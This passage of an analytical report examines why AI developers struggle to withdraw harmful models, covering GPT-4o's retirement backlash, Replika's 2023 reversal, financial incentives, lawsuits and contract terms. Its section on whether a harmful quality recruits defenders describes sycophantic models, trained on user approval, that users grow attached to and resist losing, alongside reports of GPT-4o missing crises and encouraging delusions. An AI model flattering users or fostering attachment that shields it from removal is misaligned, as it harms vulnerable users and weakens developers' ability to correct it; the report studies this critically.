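A small number of people wrote many of the posts in these studies. Ten accounts wrote 28% of Lai's posts, and the accounts in Wu's sample averaged almost ten posts each. Even 6,270 accounts are a tiny fraction of the hundreds of millions of people who used ChatGPT. People posting in public may also express more grief or anger than they feel. The percentages therefore describe the campaign rather than GPT-4o's users as a whole.

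Kirk and colleagues provide a better starting point for the wider population. Before their experiment, they surveyed the British adults taking part and found that a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. Most of these users turned to general-purpose products such as ChatGPT. But someone who confides in ChatGPT may not care which model answers, and the survey did not establish how many people would object to a replacement. Most likely, a small share of users feel strongly about one model, but ChatGPT has so many users that this could still be a great many people.

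A small group can still reach the people who decide. In Lai's sample, 39% of the replies addressed Altman's personal account. On a live podcast in February 2026, a host told Altman thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

Developers are less likely to hear from people whom a model has harmed. Keeman and Keeman point out that someone in a crisis is in no position to judge whether the model recognised it. Someone with a delusion that the model encourages may even admire the model. An executive who judges a model by the messages that arrive in the first few days after its withdrawal will therefore hear mostly from people who want it back.

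### Replika's reversal in 2023

Luka, the smaller company that owns Replika, went through something similar two and a half years before OpenAI. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexually inappropriate content. Luka strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, for users everywhere. Companions that had joined in such scenes now changed the subject. On 24 March, Luka let people who had signed up before February return to their original companions, with erotic role-play restored. De Freitas and colleagues describe the restoration as a response to the outcry over the feature's removal.

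The feature had done some harm. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), a study of Replika's user reviews, found complaints that the companion made unsolicited sexual advances. Some reviewers wrote that the advances continued after they had said they were minors.

Luka's decision was at most a partial reversal. The company had tightened its age checks, which partly addressed the regulator's complaint, and it did not restore the feature for newer users. It had also kept the underlying product running when it removed the feature. Still, as in OpenAI's case, an abrupt removal caused an outcry, and the company then restored access for the customers who were already attached.

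To measure the reaction, De Freitas and colleagues compared 3,072 posts on Replika's Reddit forums from the weeks before the change with 9,721 from the weeks after it. Negative posts rose from about 23 to 141 a day. Posts mentioning a refund rose from 3 to 321, and posts with phrases that suggest poor mental health rose from 4 to 63. The forums' moderators posted links to suicide prevention services. These automated counts are rough, though. When two of the researchers read 100 posts on subjects such as depression, they found that 34 clearly described someone's struggles, and 32 attributed these to the change in Replika.

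The same team then tested whether letting users go back to the old version would reduce their distress. They asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update that either left their companion unchanged or made it cold and distant. Among those who imagined a cold companion, mourning averaged 51 out of 100 without the option to go back and 39 with it. The researchers recommend that managers offer this option to protect against a crisis like Replika's. The advice is reasonable for an update that went wrong by accident, but a developer that withdraws a model because it is dangerous cannot follow it without making that model available again.

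An option to go back may also have a downside. In the same experiment, among people whose companion had not changed, the offer raised mourning from 8 to 16, perhaps because it made them suspect a hidden change. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who believed they could still recover a companion tended to keep trying, sometimes in a cycle they described as an addiction, while those who saw the loss as final tended to reflect on it and move on. However, the paper's summary also lists repeated attempts among some users who thought the loss was permanent. OpenAI's restoration of GPT-4o in August 2025 gave users good reason to believe that the next removal would be reversible too. That may have prolonged the protest in 2026, although no study has tested this.

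### Does a harmful quality recruit its own defenders?

Some critics of GPT-4o argue that what made the model harmful also led people to defend it. Keeman and Keeman report a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can influence them to oppose its removal. The model would not have to intend this. OpenAI trained updates to GPT-4o on the answers users preferred, and such training could select for a model that people are reluctant to lose.

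Experiments support parts of this argument. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked one to continue with. They picked the sycophantic one 55% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that sycophantic answers can harm users' judgement, and warns that developers have an incentive to keep models sycophantic if people prefer and trust them. Kirk and colleagues add that the short-term preferences typically used in training overestimate how much people will like a relationship-seeking model in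 the long run.

One weakness in the argument is that more flattery does not always win a model more defenders. Users objected loudly to the April 2025 update that produced the most flattering version of GPT-4o, and OpenAI rolled it back within days. Kirk and colleagues found that both liking and attachment were highest for moderately warm models and fell when the warmth became intense, which may explain the reaction. A grossly sycophantic model will draw many complaints, so a mildly sycophantic one is more likely to stay in service long enough for people to grow attached to it.

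The quality that harms users may also differ from the one that attracts them. In Keeman and Keeman's tests, GPT-4o's weakness was that it missed crises, which is not what users praised it for. No study has yet followed individual users to find out whether those the model harmed most were also the ones who campaigned for it.

The argument also applies only to some dangers. If a developer had to withdraw a model because it helped people break into computer networks, most of its defenders would be attached to it for reasons unrelated to the danger. They would still object, and the developer would face much the same pressure. Saying that training produced users' attachment also doesn't refute their complaints. If a user complains that OpenAI broke a promise to give notice, the complaint is right or wrong regardless of how the user feels about the model.

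### What users stand to lose

Users who object to a removal have a reasonable case, since some report that a model helped them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that some people valued ChatGPT's validation as easily available support, and it includes an account of benefits to one woman's mental health. A clinical psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that isolated or neurodivergent people might benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot. She also expected some to grieve for GPT-4o as they would for a friend.

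The experimental evidence on whether users benefit is mixed. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier study, in which AI companions reduced loneliness, but Kirk and colleagues found that a month of conversations with AI had no discernible benefit for people's psychological or social health. The results may differ because Kirk and colleagues recruited a cross-section of adults, most of whom were not looking for a companion. A model could provide no benefit to the average user but still matter a great deal to someone with few other people to talk to.

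A removal can distress users even when there is a good reason for it. After lawsuits over the deaths of young users, the companion service Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chat. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call the ban much needed, but report that several users described it as "absolute hell". They note that no major companion service had designed a proper ending for its users, who got silence or a corporate announcement.

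A developer should take this distress into account when deciding how to withdraw a model and, in close cases, whether to withdraw it. Advance notice, a period in which both the old and new models are available, and help with moving would all reduce the distress, and they should be standard for a routine retirement. They are harder to justify when a model is hurting people, because each week of notice exposes people to that harm for another week.

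Naito argues that developers should act before attachment spreads, because each later change will be harder for them. His posts cover only two days and cannot show how the difficulty grows over time, but the advice is sensible for problems that testing can find early. It is much harder to follow for harm like GPT-4o's, which became clear only after months of use, when many users were already attached to the model.

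Some remedies in the literature would still be possible in an emergency. Lai suggests archives, optional access to old models, and ways of carrying parts of a relationship over to a new model. Continued access would defeat the purpose of withdrawing a model for safety reasons, but a developer could let users keep their conversations and tell them plainly why it withdrew the model and that the model would not return in its old form.

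## When does a company have a financial reason to keep a harmful model available?

A developer that withdraws a model may face protest and also loses revenue, which it has to weigh against what the model might later cost it in lawsuits, fines and lost trust. A company that cared only about profit would keep a harmful model available as long as it expected to lose less by keeping it than by withdrawing it. This calculation leaves out most of the harm, which falls on other people.

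OpenAI and Anthropic both say they have purposes beyond profit, and their executives may well act on them. The rule helps identify when those purposes would have to outweigh profit.

### A worked example

Suppose withdrawing a model would cost its developer $300 million in lost sales and departing customers. If the developer keeps the model, there is a 10% chance of a disaster that would cost the developer $800 million and other people $5 billion. (These figures are invented.) The developer multiplies its own possible loss by the probability and gets $80 million. That is less than $300 million, so it keeps the model.

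| | Expected cost of keeping the model | Cost of withdrawing it |
|---|---|---|
| To the company | $80 million | $300 million |
| To other people | $500 million | Not counted |
| Total | $580 million | $300 million |

For everyone combined, keeping the model costs almost twice as much as withdrawing it. The company would withdraw it only if it thought the chance of disaster was above 37.5%, because 37.5% of $800 million is $300 million. Someone who counted everybody's losses would withdraw it at just over 5%. Between those two figures, the company has a financial reason to keep a model that it ought to withdraw. Its executives could believe there was a one-in-three chance of disaster and still find it cheaper to keep the model available.

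The example simplifies the other side of the comparison. Users lose something when a company withdraws a model, as GPT-4o's users did, so withdrawal does more harm than the table shows. But some of the company's lost sales go to competitors, so they aren't a loss to society. If customers move to a competitor's model that is just as dangerous, withdrawal also prevents less harm.

Courts can narrow the gap by making the company pay for harm to others. In this example, withdrawal would become cheaper only if the company had to pay more than 44% of the $5 billion. A penalty for breaking a promise to withdraw would also make keeping the model more expensive. Neither works well for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it has.

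A company can also look for a cheaper alternative to withdrawal. Suppose a $20 million filter halves the chance of disaster, cutting the company's expected loss from $80 million to $40 million. Buying the filter leaves the company $20 million better off. Other people still face expected harm of $250 million, and the company now has even less reason to withdraw the model because less of its own money is at risk. OpenAI's decision in September 2025 to route sensitive conversations away from GPT-4o fits this pattern, although there is no evidence that anyone at the company made such a calculation.

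All of this depends on the 10% estimate, which usually comes from someone who works for the company. The cost of withdrawing the model will show up in the next quarter's results, while the disaster may never happen, and an estimate of 5% would be hard to prove wrong.

### Old models and flagships

By early 2026, GPT-4o was worth little to OpenAI in subscriptions. Suppose it had 800,000 users, the figure that circulated in the press. If each paid $20 a month and a quarter of them left when OpenAI removed the model, the company would lose 200,000 subscriptions, or about $48 million a year, less whatever it saved by not running the model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries put OpenAI's valuation at $500 billion in late 2025.

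The 800,000 figure is uncertain, and the one-quarter share is a guess. When OpenAI first removed GPT-4o in August 2025, some users announced that they had cancelled their subscriptions (Ticong, 2025, *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*), but such announcements don't show how many people left. Even if all 800,000 had cancelled, the loss would have been $192 million a year.

Suspending a flagship model for one day could put more revenue at risk than a year of GPT-4o cancellations. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Assuming one model earned 30% of that, it brought in about $55 million a day. An 18-day suspension, about as long as the one that followed a US government order in June 2026, would put about $1 billion at risk. Some customers would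 switch to another Claude model, reducing the loss, but others might leave for good, increasing it.

How customers pay also affects how quickly a company loses revenue when it withdraws a model. A subscriber who loses a model for two weeks may not bother to cancel, but a customer who pays by use stops paying for that model at once. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from charging for the text its models process, and a smaller part comes from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). The developer's costs do not stop as quickly. Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure.

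Anthropic could afford the direct loss from such a suspension if it thought the reason was good enough. A further $1 billion loss would nearly triple its operating loss of $567 million for the quarter, but it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. It also gave up about $600 million through price cuts and discounts between the second and third quarters.

A company could lose more from investors' reactions than from lost sales, particularly if it is about to sell shares to the public. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, modelled how the June suspension affected Anthropic's prospects. Its pessimistic estimate of the company's valuation was about $627 billion during the suspension and about $720 billion after it ended, although its median estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. These estimates come from one forecaster's model, and a voluntary withdrawal would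 not carry the threat of further orders that a government-ordered suspension does.

The cost of withdrawal can also grow quickly. In the third quarter of 2025 Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion, so the same calculation would have put only about $82 million at risk. Following a policy written then would now put roughly twelve times as much money at risk. The company's possible liability has probably grown too, since more people use its models, but nobody can say whether it has grown as fast.

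A developer that expects someone else to force a costly withdrawal has a reason to test its model more carefully before release. Fortune (2026) suggested that the June order might make OpenAI hesitate before releasing its next model, for fear of losing billions in revenue the same way. But if the developer itself decides whether to withdraw a model, the high cost may lead it to keep the model available.

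Withdrawing a model tends to cost a company least at the beginning and end of the model's life. Early on, few customers have built anything on it, and the developer may still be giving it away. Anthropic planned to include its Claude Fable 5 model in subscriptions at no extra cost until 22 June 2026 and then charge for it by use, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*. By the end, a successor has taken most of the customers, as happened with GPT-4o. But evidence of a harm that builds slowly is likely to arrive between these two stages, when the model is most valuable to the company.

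### How much did usage influence OpenAI?

Subscriptions understate what GPT-4o was worth to OpenAI at its height. People inside the company credited it with helping to cause big jumps in ChatGPT's daily users in 2024 and 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal article in To Vima. ChatGPT's features and fame, among other things, also changed during those years, so nobody can say how much of the growth came from the model. But executives' beliefs about its value matter more to the decision to withdraw it than its true contribution does.

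Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company, which it later bought, to track how often people used ChatGPT. Turley recalled that this was controversial among colleagues who cared about impressive research and asked why usage mattered. By April 2025, the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. The flattering update that OpenAI released that month did well on this measure.

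Users' approval also influenced the model's training. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the influence of the main reward signal. This complicates the rule, which treats the harm and the cost of withdrawal as separate quantities. When a model harms people by flattering them, more flattery can increase both, so withdrawal may cost the company most when the model is doing the most harm.

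In October 2025, Turley warned staff about competition in what he called a "Code Orange", and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The same month, Altman assured users that OpenAI had no plans to remove GPT-4o. No reporting shows that the target led to the assurance, but executives trying to increase daily use had an obvious reason not to anger devoted customers.

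An older episode also fits the rule. In 2020, OpenAI's staff argued over whether Replika should be allowed to use its technology, given how dependent some users had become. The two companies stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. By October 2025, it was preparing to allow erotic conversations for adult ChatGPT users. OpenAI had adopted the ban before ChatGPT existed, when it had few consumers to lose, and planned to lift it when it was competing hard for them. Altman explained the change by saying that the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems, and some employees had argued in 2020 that adults should be free to choose.

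OpenAI did not always put usage first. It withdrew the April update although trial users had liked it, and it made GPT-5 less validating than GPT-4o. A spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company tracks whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. That is reasonable, since people do return to useful products. But the measure does not distinguish users who return because the model helped them from those who return because they can't stop, and the model may be harming the second group.

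### What lawsuits add to the cost of keeping a model

Lawsuits make the company bear some of the cost of harm to others. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager from California, filed their wrongful-death suit only after OpenAI had restored GPT-4o in August 2025. By the time the company removed the model for good, it faced 13 consolidated cases.

The litigation has since grown. California's courts are handling many of the cases together in San Francisco as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), which also includes suits from Los Angeles, Alameda and San Diego. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs, who are suing OpenAI and Microsoft, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The group had grown to 33 cases by 1 December, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco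 Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

In April a federal judge refused to pause a separate suit over ChatGPT's alleged role in two deaths (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). On 14 October, eight state attorneys general announced their own suits. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), Bernard and Hendrix compared these suits to the claims that Meta had recently settled over teenagers' use of social media.

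Not all of these cases concern GPT-4o. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, counted more than 50 suits in September, but 30 were new claims by survivors of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, added to seven earlier claims over the same attack. The plaintiffs in these claims accuse OpenAI of encouraging the shooter and failing to warn the police. *Case Update*, by Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the families in the California proceeding, describes the coordinated suits as arising from GPT-4o, but that no longer fits all 33. In one, a 15-year-old began expressing suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT in late March 2026, weeks after OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from individual accounts. OpenAI still faces legal exposure after retiring GPT-4o because plaintiffs also blame its later models.

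The families may also find it hard to win. They want the court to treat ChatGPT as a product so they can claim strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it took reasonable care. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, in which case the families would have to rely on claims such as negligence. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have usually viewed software as a service and that it is unclear whether they will extend strict liability to chatbots. If the families won, every developer operating in the court's jurisdiction would face a higher expected cost for keeping a harmful model available.

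Much of the harm never reaches a court. By February 2026 the Human Line Project, a victim-support group, had collected 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most of them involving GPT-4o, according to To Vima. OpenAI faced only 13 lawsuits in the consolidated cases at that time. The group's list is not a legal finding, and some of the people on it may have no claim.

The lawsuits could plausibly have given OpenAI enough financial reason to retire GPT-4o. A profit-seeking company would ignore compensation it already owed and count only the new claims that withdrawal would prevent, plus any extra damages for keeping the model after learning of the harm. If each new claim cost OpenAI $5 million, preventing ten a year would outweigh the estimated $48 million in lost subscriptions. For the imaginary flagship, an 18-day suspension would have to prevent 200 such claims to cover its cost. Litigation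 can therefore push a company to retire an old model while having almost no effect on its decision about a new one.

Lawsuits are also slow. Raine died in April 2025, and more than a year and a half later the California court had not settled whether ChatGPT is a product. In an emergency, executives would have to guess how judges would rule years afterwards.

### Fast withdrawals and a slower one

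Companies have sometimes withdrawn AI products within days without any court or regulator ordering them to.

| Product | Main complaint | Company's response |
|---|---|---|
| Tay, Microsoft's chatbot (2016) | Toxic output | Shut down after 16 hours |
| Galactica, Meta's model for scientific text (2022) | Invented facts | Taken down after three days |
| Images of people in Google's Gemini (2024) | Historically inaccurate pictures | Paused about three weeks after launch, within days of the outcry |
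| Meta's Instagram image feature (2026) | Use of people's photos without asking them | Removed after three days |
| Image editing in xAI's Grok (2026) | Sexualised pictures of real people | Restricted in stages over about two weeks |

Withdrawing an AI feature can be easy, as Meta's image feature shows. It let anyone generate an image of another person by typing the username of a public Instagram account, and it included those accounts unless their owners found the opt-out setting. Meta launched it on Tuesday 7 July 2026 and had removed it by Friday, conceding that it had "missed the mark" (PYMNTS, *Meta Shuts Down AI Image Tool Following Backlash*, 2026). *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) describes an AI feature in Google Earth that lasted only a day.

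These products were new, and few people had come to rely on them. Meta lost no direct sales by removing its feature, which was free, while each day of headlines damaged its reputation. Under the rule, a company has little financial reason to keep such a product. Google and Meta also each withdrew less than a whole model. Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people for about six months, until it had a newer image model, but left the chatbot running. A developer can more easily keep a feature withdrawn if the rest of its product still earns money.

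Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X were asking Grok to edit photographs of women, and in some cases children, to show them undressed or in very little clothing. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, first limited image requests on X to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of people who could misuse the feature but kept it available to those who paid. About five days later, after regulators in several countries had begun to act, the company announced that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing, including for subscribers.

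Money may not explain the delay. xAI had promoted Grok as less restricted than its rivals, so a quick retreat would have embarrassed it. It also tried to block one use of a feature and keep the rest, which is technically harder than switching the whole feature off. But the people in the pictures were mostly not the customers requesting them, so xAI lost no sales when many of those harmed objected. Some women have since sued, and in September a federal judge in California refused to pause their proposed class action or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

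The five cases differ in too many ways to prove that the fast withdrawals were fast because they cost little. They do show that public anger can force a company to withdraw a product or to restore one, depending on who is angry. Many of the people who objected to Meta's feature feared what others would do with their photos, while those who objected to losing GPT-4o were its most devoted users. In April 2025, users demanded that OpenAI remove the flattering update, and in August users demanded that it bring back GPT-4o.

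Public anger also depends on people being able to see the harm. Anyone could recognise a Gemini picture or a Grok edit as wrong from a screenshot, and thousands of people could share it within hours. A conversation that slowly deepens one person's delusion is much harder to notice. If a model gave useful help to someone planning a biological attack, the public would probably see nothing until the attack, so a company that waited for an outcry would act too late.

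## What do contracts allow a developer to withdraw, and how fast?

Contracts rarely prevent a developer from withdrawing a dangerous model quickly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon promise customers weeks or months of notice before a planned retirement, but each can still end access sooner, and OpenAI and Anthropic have strictly limited what they would owe customers for doing so. Business customers pressure developers mainly because they have built software around a particular model and may have nothing ready to replace it.

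### Notice of a planned retirement

OpenAI's standard business agreement (May 2025 version) covers the API, while its *Terms of Use* (2026) cover individual ChatGPT accounts. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024) have since been replaced, but *Unilateral Suspension Right*, from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, records an almost identical suspension clause in May 2026. Amazon sells other companies' models through Bedrock. AWS's *Model lifecycle* applies to Bedrock models launched since 7 September 2026, and its *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* applies to older ones.

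| Service | Notice of a planned retirement | Minimum availability | Grounds for ending access early |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | 6 months; 3 for specialised variants; as little as 2 weeks for previews | None stated | Legal duty; breach by the customer; use that risks harm |
| ChatGPT for individuals | Advance notice if OpenAI discontinues a service; no set period for a single model | None stated | Legal duty; breach by the user; use that could cause harm |
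| Anthropic's API | 60 days | Usually a year from release, as a tentative date | Legal bar; breach by the customer; risk to the service; higher costs; loss of a supplier |
| Amazon Bedrock | 6 months or 45 days for newer models | 12 months for older models; a date on the model card for some newer ones | Amazon may discontinue any model with notice |

These are standard terms. A large customer may have negotiated better ones, and under OpenAI's agreement a signed order form overrides the standard text.

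The notice periods are also less firm than they look. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI told developers that it would shut down the last two GPT-4o snapshots on 14 January 2027. That is three months' notice for models that appear to qualify for six, and OpenAI gave no safety or compliance reason in the announcement for the shorter period. A developer complained on OpenAI's forum that the shutdown lacked the required notice, but the shutdown is still scheduled. Customers might argue that OpenAI is in breach, because it guarantees in its agreement that the service will match its documentation, which includes the notice policy. But they would have to show that the difference between the service and the documentation was material.

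Amazon's promise has a similar weakness. Under its older policy, Amazon keeps a model on Bedrock for at least 12 months, but its service terms, as ConductAtlas quotes them, let it discontinue any model "at any time with notice". Anthropic has kept to its policy, but its recent notice periods have been close to the minimum. It announced Claude Opus 3's retirement about six months ahead, while its six retirement announcements since December 2025 have each given between 60 and 62 days.

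### Can a developer withdraw a model overnight?

OpenAI's agreement with business customers allows it to suspend a customer without warning when this is reasonably necessary to stop a "Security Emergency". The agreement defines that as use by the customer, or by the customer's own users, that could reasonably lead to a security risk, a credible risk of harm or certain other problems. This definition covers misuse by a customer more clearly than it covers a danger in the model itself. If OpenAI learned that a model was putting hidden flaws into code, it could argue that every customer's use carried a credible risk. But if a few criminals were using the model to plan an attack, an accounting firm could argue that its own use was harmless and that OpenAI had agreed to make reasonable efforts to tailor any suspension narrowly.

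OpenAI can withdraw a model more easily. Its standard agreement gives customers access to its services without naming any model, and it allows OpenAI to update those services. If an update materially reduces what the services can do, OpenAI has to notify customers, who then have five business days to decide whether to leave. OpenAI does not have to wait for their decision. Its retirement policy, *Deprecations*, also allows a faster timeline when safety requires one. A copy from the summer of 2026 included a promise of "as much notice as reasonably possible" in such cases, but the current version no longer has that sentence. Together, the agreement and the policy probably allow OpenAI to remove a model for everyone overnight.

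Anthropic's position is less clear. It may suspend access when it reasonably believes there is a risk *to* its services, which sounds more like a cyberattack than a model that endangers the public. It may also suspend access if serving the customer would become materially more expensive, so the terms cover a rise in Anthropic's own costs more plainly than a danger to other people. Anthropic can end a customer's whole contract for any reason on 30 days' notice, which is slow for an emergency. It still had this right in May 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Termination for Convenience and Immediate Termination*.

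Its 60-day retirement policy has no stated exception for safety. However, a temporary suspension may not count as a retirement, and the 2024 terms offer the service only "as available", so a customer would struggle to insist on a particular model. Anthropic's consumer terms more directly allow it to cut off a user without notice to prevent harm, according to ConductAtlas.

A developer has the clearest protection when the law forces it to act. OpenAI and Anthropic may both stop serving customers immediately if continuing would be illegal, and OpenAI's agreement also excuses failures caused by government action. In June 2026, for example, the US government ordered Anthropic to withdraw two models. A developer that acts on its own judgement, before any official has noticed the danger, has to rely on the vaguer clauses. That could tempt a cautious legal department to wait for an order.

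Developers could easily remove the doubt by explicitly reserving the right to withdraw any model they judge dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues recommended something similar in 2023. A developer can also release a risky model as a preview. OpenAI does not promise in its *Service terms* (2026) that preview services will run without interruption, and it advises businesses not to build critical products on preview models unless they can switch models at short notice.

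### What could customers claim?

A business that lost a model without warning would recover little under the standard terms. OpenAI's agreement excludes lost profits and caps its total liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A company that pays OpenAI $10,000 a month and loses $1 million in profit when its product fails could recover at most $120,000, and none of that for the lost profit. The limits do not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, so a customer might argue that a deliberate withdrawal was misconduct, but that argument would be hard to win against a company trying to prevent harm. Anthropic's terms exclude all liability for a suspension.

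A business that has promised OpenAI a minimum amount of spending owes the unpaid part when the agreement ends, unless the business ended it for cause. It is unclear whether losing an important model would count as cause.

No user appears to have won a consumer-law claim over a removed model. OpenAI promises individuals a refund for prepaid, unused services if it discontinues a service. But a subscriber who loses GPT-4o still has ChatGPT, so OpenAI could treat the removal as a change to the service, and its terms allow changes for safety reasons. The terms also send most disputes to private arbitration, ban class actions, and cap liability at $100 or the previous year's payments, whichever is greater. Few people would arbitrate alone over a $20 subscription, and because arbitration is private, the public might never hear of a win.

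Local law can override some of these limits, and different terms apply in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. A subscriber who paid for a year because OpenAI advertised a particular model would have a better case than one who paid monthly. Even so, OpenAI has much more to fear from the families suing it over harm they blame on ChatGPT than from users who want a removed model back.

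### Why business customers find it hard to move

Even when a contract permits withdrawal, withdrawing a model can break a customer's software. Developers who build on a model adjust their instructions until its answers are reliable, and those instructions may work less well on another model. On OpenAI's forum, one developer asked the company to keep GPT-4.1 until it had "a genuine behavioral replacement". Another feared that losing an image model would spoil the look of a game.

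Some customers have fine-tuned a model by training it on their own examples. OpenAI shuts down each fine-tuned version together with the model it came from. From 6 January 2027, even active customers will be unable to create new fine-tuned models through OpenAI's self-service system. The company is due to shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in the API on 14 January, and a business that relies on a fine-tuned version of either will have to find another way to get the behaviour it paid for.

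Some customers seem to stay with an old model because moving is hard, even when it costs more. VentureBeat reported that in November 2025 GPT-4o cost twice as much as the newer GPT-5.1 for input text and the same for output text. Usage of GPT-4o was relatively low by then, so most developers had probably moved or had never used it. Those who remained were paying extra, though some may not have got round to switching.

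OpenAI advises customers to run typical requests through both the old and the new model and compare the results before switching. An overnight withdrawal leaves no time for this, so customers would need to have tested a substitute in advance. The late migrations in Kim's study of public code suggest that few have. Businesses in regulated fields may need even longer. OpenAI now sells versions of ChatGPT for healthcare and financial services, where a customer may have to validate a replacement and document the validation before staff can use it.

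The disruption also affects people who never chose the model. Make, a company whose customers build automated workflows, warned in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow using either of two retiring Claude models would fail after that date. Each customer had to find the affected steps and choose a replacement.

These customers give a developer a legitimate reason to hesitate, because withdrawing a model that a hospital uses to sort urgent messages could hurt patients. The fallback model and the list of critical users that O'Brien and colleagues proposed would reduce that risk, but the developer would have to prepare both before the emergency. Otherwise the harm to customers becomes an argument for leaving a dangerous model in service, and that argument gets stronger as more businesses adopt the model.

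### When a cloud partner runs the model

GPT-4o's retirement date depended on the service and the type of deployment. In February 2026, after OpenAI had removed the model from ChatGPT, Patel asked on Microsoft's support site whether the related GPT-4o mini would also disappear from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service (*Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well*, 2026). He needed to switch "before my prod goes down". According to the answer he accepted, Azure had its own timetable, under which standard deployments of GPT-4o's May and August 2024 snapshots would end on 31 March 2026 and other types on 1 October.

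OpenAI's own API kept both snapshots for longer. The August version is due to remain there until eleven months after GPT-4o's removal from individual ChatGPT accounts, and more than nine months after Azure's first cut-off date. These differences are only a nuisance in a routine retirement, but in a safety withdrawal they would leave the model available to some people long after others had lost it, so the developer would need every partner to act at once.

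The public terms do not settle whether a developer can force cloud companies to withdraw a model, and the contracts between them are largely confidential. AWS has told Bedrock customers that a model's provider may privately agree to continue their access after the model's end date, so a model can remain in use after the public timetable lists it as withdrawn. OpenAI's help page *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* states that GPT-4o is no longer available in ChatGPT, but also lists it among the older models that an organisation's administrators can switch on.

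A partner can also make it harder to notice that a model needs withdrawing. Under Anthropic's (2024) terms for customers using Claude through Google's cloud, Anthropic's technology gave it no access to their prompts or the model's answers. Businesses have good reasons to want that privacy, but if a customer on such a platform misused the model, Anthropic would probably have to learn of it from Google or a third party.

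### A customer that saw the supplier's control as a danger

The Pentagon has objected to a developer's control over its model in a dispute that did not involve a withdrawal. Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

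The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court accepted that argument and upheld the company's designation as a supply chain risk by two votes to one, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Anthropic sees the dispute as being about the limits it asked for. It had more success in California, where a federal court found in August that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case it had lost, The Next Web reported. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

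The Pentagon has a reasonable military worry that a supplier could change or disable a tool during an operation. But a developer needs the same control to withdraw a harmful model. If other powerful customers follow the Pentagon, they may insist on copies that the developer cannot switch off, or on contracts that forbid it to do so. A developer that agreed would lose the power to withdraw the model from the customers who could do the most damage with it.

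## Can a developer commit in advance to withdraw a model?

Before it releases a model, a developer can promise to withdraw it if it proves dangerous. The promise is easy to make at that stage because the model has no customers. It becomes hard to keep only when the developer has to act on it, and by then the developer may want to change it. Most leading developers have published safety frameworks, which describe what they will do as their models become more dangerous. In these, they promise a good deal about delaying a release but very little about withdrawing a released model. In 2026, Anthropic rewrote its main promise, and OpenAI had to apply one of its own for the first time.

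### Why a sincere promise may not hold

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if the person who made it will want to abandon it when it is time to carry it out, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave an example in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A government does not want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it sincerely announces that it will not pay for flood defences there. People have no reason to believe this, because once the houses exist, protecting them will be the better choice. So they build, and the government pays for the defences.

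Businesses that build on an AI model likewise have little reason to prepare a substitute if they doubt that the developer would ever withdraw the model. Their lack of a substitute then gives the developer an excuse for backing down.

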